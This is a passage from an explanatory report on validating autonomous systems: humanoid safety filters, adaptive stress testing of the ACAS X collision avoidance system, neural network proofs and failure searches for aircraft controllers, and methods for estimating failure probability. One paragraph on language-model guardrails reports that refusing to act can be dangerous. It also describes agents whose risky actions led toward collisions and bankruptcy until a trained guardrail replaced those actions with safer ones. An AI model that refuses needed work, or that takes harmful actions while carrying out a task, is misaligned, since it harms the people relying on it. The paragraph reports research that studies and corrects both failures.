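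Three outside researchers, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), then made the simulated task harder in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*. With five obstacles, four of the five filters avoided all collisions, while the safe set algorithm spent 166 time steps in collision. With thirty obstacles, every filter failed, spending between 96 and 646 steps in collision. These failures occurred without any added sensor errors. Some runs repeatedly returned "No Solution", which suggests that the filter could find no action that satisfied all its constraints at once.

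When the researchers added random errors to the measured distances, one older filter, which pushes the robot away from obstacles, performed much worse, while two others stayed fairly stable. Delaying the distances by up to ten steps affected all the filters. Ghosh and colleagues call the noise and delay results preliminary, and they tested only one kind of task. Still, the results give good reason not to assume that a filter's theoretical guarantee will hold for a robot in a crowded room.

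Sun and colleagues had acknowledged much of this. Their filters assume that the robot can reach any commanded speed immediately, and they left errors in the robot's model for future work. Other projects in the Intelligent Control Lab tackle parts of the problem:

- The implicit safe set algorithm builds its index by querying a simulator, so nobody has to write down the robot's equations. It had no safety violations on a standard set of simulated tasks and kept about 95% of the reward earned by leading alternatives.
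- ASAP records how a real humanoid's movements differ from the simulated ones, then trains a correction and uses it to retrain the controller.
- ViSafe, a camera-based collision avoidance system for aircraft, combines a safety filter with real flight tests, in which aircraft approached each other at up to 144 kilometers per hour.

The first project relies on the accuracy of the simulator instead of the equations, but the simulator can also be wrong. The other two use evidence from real machines, which is probably the better approach, but evidence from a limited number of tests can't extend a proof to every situation.

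### Language models and industry

Liu has also helped apply the idea of a filter to language models that take actions for people. Most guardrails for these models detect and block dangerous outputs, but refusing to act can also be dangerous, for example in a moving car. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail that replaces a risky action with a safer one. In simulated driving and online commerce, it steered the models away from collisions and bankruptcy while they continued their tasks. The guardrail learns by trial and error, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

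Liu's industrial work is mostly in manufacturing. She co-founded Instinct Robotics, a start-up that grew out of a funded research project, according to her laboratory's 2025 announcement. Her Intelligent Control Lab biography lists Boeing, Siemens and Lockheed Martin among the supporters of her research, and Amazon gave her an award for a project on "provably safe" interaction between people and robots. This support shows that companies want safer robots, but there is no public evidence that Instinct or any of these supporters has used her neural network verification in a product.

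## How did Ritchie Lee, Kyle Julian and Anthony Corso use the search for failures?

Ritchie Lee helped invent a way to search for failures in simulations that are too complicated for proof. Kyle Julian combined it with proof techniques, and Anthony Corso surveyed it alongside alternative methods.

### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and three colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Random simulation rarely makes a mature system fail. Engineers can make almost any system fail with an unfair enough test, but a simulated car can't avoid another car that swerves into its lane at the last moment, so they learn little about the first car from such a collision.

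Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, divide a simulation into the system under test and its environment. At each step the environment produces disturbances, which are random events such as a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn. A statistical model supplies the probability of each one. Normally chance picks the disturbances, but here a reinforcement learning program picks them, and it learns by trial and error to earn the highest score:

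score = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ + (*R* if the system fails, or −*d* if it doesn't)

The *p*s are the probabilities of the chosen disturbances, *R* is a reward for reaching a failure, and *d* is the miss distance, such as how close two aircraft came to each other. The miss distance lets the program measure its progress before it has found any failure. If *R* is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then searches for a more likely way to cause it.

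Suppose two sequences of three disturbances both end in a collision:

| Sequence | Probabilities | Product | Sum of logarithms (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.005 | −1 − 1 − 0.301 = −2.301 |
| B | 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.0081 | −2 − 0.046 − 0.046 = −2.092 |

Sequence B contains the least likely single step, but it is more likely overall and has the higher score. The logarithms turn a product into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning programs because they maximize the total of many small rewards.

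The program doesn't need access to the simulator's inner workings. Simulators usually take their random events from a number generator whose output depends entirely on a starting number, called a seed, so the program chooses seeds instead of choosing gusts and turns directly. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same run, the program can return to a promising moment and try different seeds from there, and engineers can replay any failure it finds.

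### Stress-testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues were part of the team that validated ACAS X. They tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft. ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend, and it uses lookup tables rather than neural networks. They counted a near collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The differential version of the method runs two simulators with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline system. The program is rewarded for making the system under test fail while the baseline stays safe. The researchers used the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which ACAS X replaces, as the baseline. They also swapped the two systems' roles.

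| What the program looked for | Starting situations | Situations where it found one |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision between two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 18 |
| Near collision among three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 25 |
| Near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS | 2,700 | 10 |
| Near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X | 2,700 | 22 |

These figures are not accident rates, because the program was trying to cause near collisions and started from situations that were already dangerous. In ordinary simulations of many thousands or millions of encounters, ACAS X had 17 to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS. When the researchers ran random simulations for the same computing time as the search, they found no near collisions.

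In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. In one of these, a pilot told to climb was already below the other aircraft when the climb began. With three aircraft, the messages that each pair exchanged to decide which should climb could conflict, so that all three received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

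The comparison showed that ACAS X tends to warn pilots later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. The researchers reported their findings to the developers, and the results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X. RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted the system in September 2018.

### Between NASA and Stanford

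Lee at NASA's Ames Research Center and Kochenderfer at Stanford developed adaptive stress testing together, with support from NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. The code went into the repository of Kochenderfer's laboratory. Mark Koren of Stanford then led a 2018 study that applied the method to self-driving cars, with Lee as a co-author.

NASA also released its own open-source package, *AdaStress*. It can control a simulator through seeds alone or, if the simulator allows it, choose the disturbances directly. NASA's web page *Robust Software Engineering* lists AdaStress among an Ames group's tools for testing software and AI. Lee worked at Ames for the contractor KBR in 2020. The page doesn't list Lee as a member of the group, but that doesn't prove Lee has left.

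Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) also applied the method to the flight management system, the cockpit computer that predicts an aircraft's path, and searched for errors in its predictions in *Adaptive stress testing of trajectory predictions in flight management systems*. Conventional avionics tests check a list of requirements. Moss wrote in a master's thesis that the aim was to find likely failures that such tests miss, so that developers could fix them before deployment.

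### Can a series of sound decisions end in a collision?

The Reluplex proofs covered one piece of advice at a time. To cover a whole encounter, Julian and Kochenderfer combined the verifier ReluVal with equations for the aircraft's motion. They divided the possible situations into small cells. For each cell, ReluVal found every piece of advice the network might give, and the equations gave every cell the aircraft could reach a second later. Their program repeated this until a near collision became reachable or the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If the set stopped changing first, no near collision could occur.

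Suppose the other aircraft is flying level, 500 to 520 feet above, and the advised aircraft is descending at 10 to 12 feet per second. A second later the gap is between 510 and 532 feet. If each cell covers 20 feet, the program marks the two cells from 500 to 540 feet, which include gaps that can't occur. These extra cases never make an unsafe system look safe, but they can prevent the program from proving that a safe system is safe.

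Parts of ACAS X were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source stand-ins. One of them, VerticalCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that it avoids every near collision with an aircraft in level flight, even if the pilot's acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. The proof failed when the pilot's response was delayed by three seconds, because the network kept reversing advice that the pilot had not yet followed. A rule against a second reversal fixed this.

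HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, was much harder to prove safe. The analysis needed 14.8 billion queries to ReluVal and 227 hours of processor time, although it covered only one speed for each aircraft, 200 and 185 feet per second. The first proof held only if both aircraft turned at exactly the expected rates. The researchers then retrained the networks to give more alerts, and could prove safety with turn rates that were off by up to 0.2 degrees per second. They couldn't prove safety when the two speeds were equal, or when measurements of the other aircraft's position could be wrong by 5%.

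In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak, who later co-created Vibecheck, and Hoang-Dung Tran studied the 45 early ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards one second at a time. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they could simply run the network on each grid point. Whenever the backward search reached a legitimate starting position, they replayed the encounter without rounding.

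They usually found a real failure in under a minute. In one case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind and the advised aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The measured angle to the other aircraft had just jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network. These failures occurred even though the sensors were perfect, the advised aircraft followed the advice instantly, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed.

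These failures are compatible with both the Reluplex proofs and the HorizontalCAS proof. A network can advise a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead, as Reluplex proved, and still advise it too late or reverse it a second later. Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute when they fixed the speeds at the values Julian and Kochenderfer had used in the HorizontalCAS proof. They also proved it safe when the advised aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but found a collision at 964 feet per second. The networks were prototypes, so the failures are not evidence about the finished ACAS Xu.

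### Steering an aircraft off a taxiway

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) combined proof tools with a search for failures to study a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They simulated a small Cessna and shrank each image to 128 gray pixels. In 400 random simulations, the aircraft was within about a meter of the taxiway's center after 20 seconds.

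They then looked for small changes to the images that would make the aircraft leave the taxiway. A program that had to choose 128 pixel changes every second would have far too many options, so they used Marabou to calculate which changes would turn the steering furthest left or right without altering any pixel by more than a set limit. The learning program then only had to choose the direction and the limit.

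When no pixel could change by more than 2% of the full brightness range, the aircraft stayed within 5 meters of the taxiway's center. At 3.5%, a constant push to the left was still too weak to force it off the taxiway, but the program found a way to do so in 21 steps by swinging the aircraft right and then sharply left. When the researchers replaced Marabou with 5,000 random patterns at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 meters from the center.

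The replay also showed that the network was easiest to fool when the aircraft crossed the center in a gap between the painted dashes, and simulations from other starting points supported this. Engineers can work on that weakness, but the result doesn't show how often a real aircraft would leave a taxiway. The researchers assumed that small pixel changes are more likely than large ones, and real skid marks and puddles look quite different from small pixel changes. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) later took up the same problem, aiming to prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway.

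The readily available public record doesn't show where Julian went after Stanford.

### Corso's survey and the probability of failure

Corso's doctoral work placed adaptive stress testing within the wider field of safety validation methods. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), which Corso wrote with Moss, Lee and others, distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. It sorts the methods into four classes.

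| Class | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Adjusts all the disturbances in a run together | Possible runs multiply exponentially with length |
| Path planning | Grows a tree of reachable situations towards a failure | Needs to know the simulator's state and copes badly with extra randomness |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns which disturbance to choose in each situation | Can need many runs and delicate training |
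| Importance sampling | Makes failures more common, then corrects for this | Needs many failures to learn where to look |

An engineer may not learn much about the cause of a failure from a single example. In 2020 Corso and Kochenderfer used a genetic algorithm to search for a short logical description of the disturbances that lead to failure. In his 2021 dissertation, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso tested a self-driving car's rules at a crosswalk with a pedestrian and at a T-intersection with several vehicles.

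Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure by simulating its causes more often than they naturally occur, then correcting for the difference. Suppose an aircraft fails only in a gust that occurs on one flight in 10,000. An engineer simulates 1,000 flights, puts the gust in half of them, and sees 300 failures. She made the gust 5,000 times too common, so she counts each failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 0.06 failures in 1,000 flights, so she estimates a failure probability of 6 in 100,000. If she had simulated 1,000 flights with gusts at their natural rate, she would probably have seen no failures.

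Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, further reduced the number of simulations. Their method builds a statistical model of where the system fails, which takes little compute to run, and uses it to choose tests where the model's predictions are uncertain, where safe and unsafe conditions meet, and where likely failures should be. They worked with the company Xwing on a network that detects runways from the air, and reported that the method was supplementing the certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Corso was not an author of this study.

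Corso co-wrote the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (2026) with Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz and Robert Moss. A bookseller listed its release date as 10 November 2026, but a free PDF was available by the time of a talk about the book at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference. The book covers failure search and probability estimation first, then formal methods for calculating which states a system can reach.

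### What does an empty search show?

Lee's program found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one. This uncertainty is the main objection to all these methods, and Bak and Tran's work shows that it matters in practice. They ran 150 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, and in every failure the advised aircraft was flying slower than 453 feet per second. The backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second, so an engineer relying on the random encounters might have wrongly concluded that faster aircraft were safe.

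Corso and colleagues describe two partial remedies. One is to calculate how high the failure rate could still be after a given number of runs without a failure. The other is to measure how well the tests cover the possible disturbances, for example by finding the largest gap between those already tried. Good coverage makes a hidden failure less plausible, although a rare one can still lie in a small gap.

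The results also depend on the simulator and the assumed probabilities. Lee's simulator left out the early warnings that make real pilots aware of nearby traffic, so it made some sudden maneuvers look more likely than they are. If the gusts in the example were really ten times more common than assumed, the true failure rate would be ten times the estimate, and running more simulations wouldn't expose the mistake.

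Proofs depend on a model too. A failure is useful even if its estimated probability is wrong, because engineers can replay it, judge whether it is realistic and fix the cause. Comparing two systems in the same simulator should also help, since many of the simulator's errors will affect both. But a search that finds no failures still doesn't guarantee that there are none.

### From safety to minerals

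Corso now works mainly on a different problem as chief technology officer of Terra AI, which makes tools for clean energy projects and the search for critical minerals. At Stanford, Corso had already applied similar methods to carbon storage and renewable energy.

Planning under uncertainty carries over from collision avoidance to mining. Suppose a mine would cost $100 million and bring in $300 million if the ore is there, and the chance of ore is 20%. Building it immediately would lose $40 million on average. If $5 million of drilling could show whether the ore is there, the company should drill first and build only if it finds ore, for an average gain of $35 million. Real drilling gives only partial answers, so the company has to plan a series of tests and revise the plan after each one. A collision avoidance system likewise has to act before it knows what the other pilot will do, and update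 its advice every second. But Terra AI uses these methods to guide investments, not to check whether AI systems are safe, so its work is not AI safety research.
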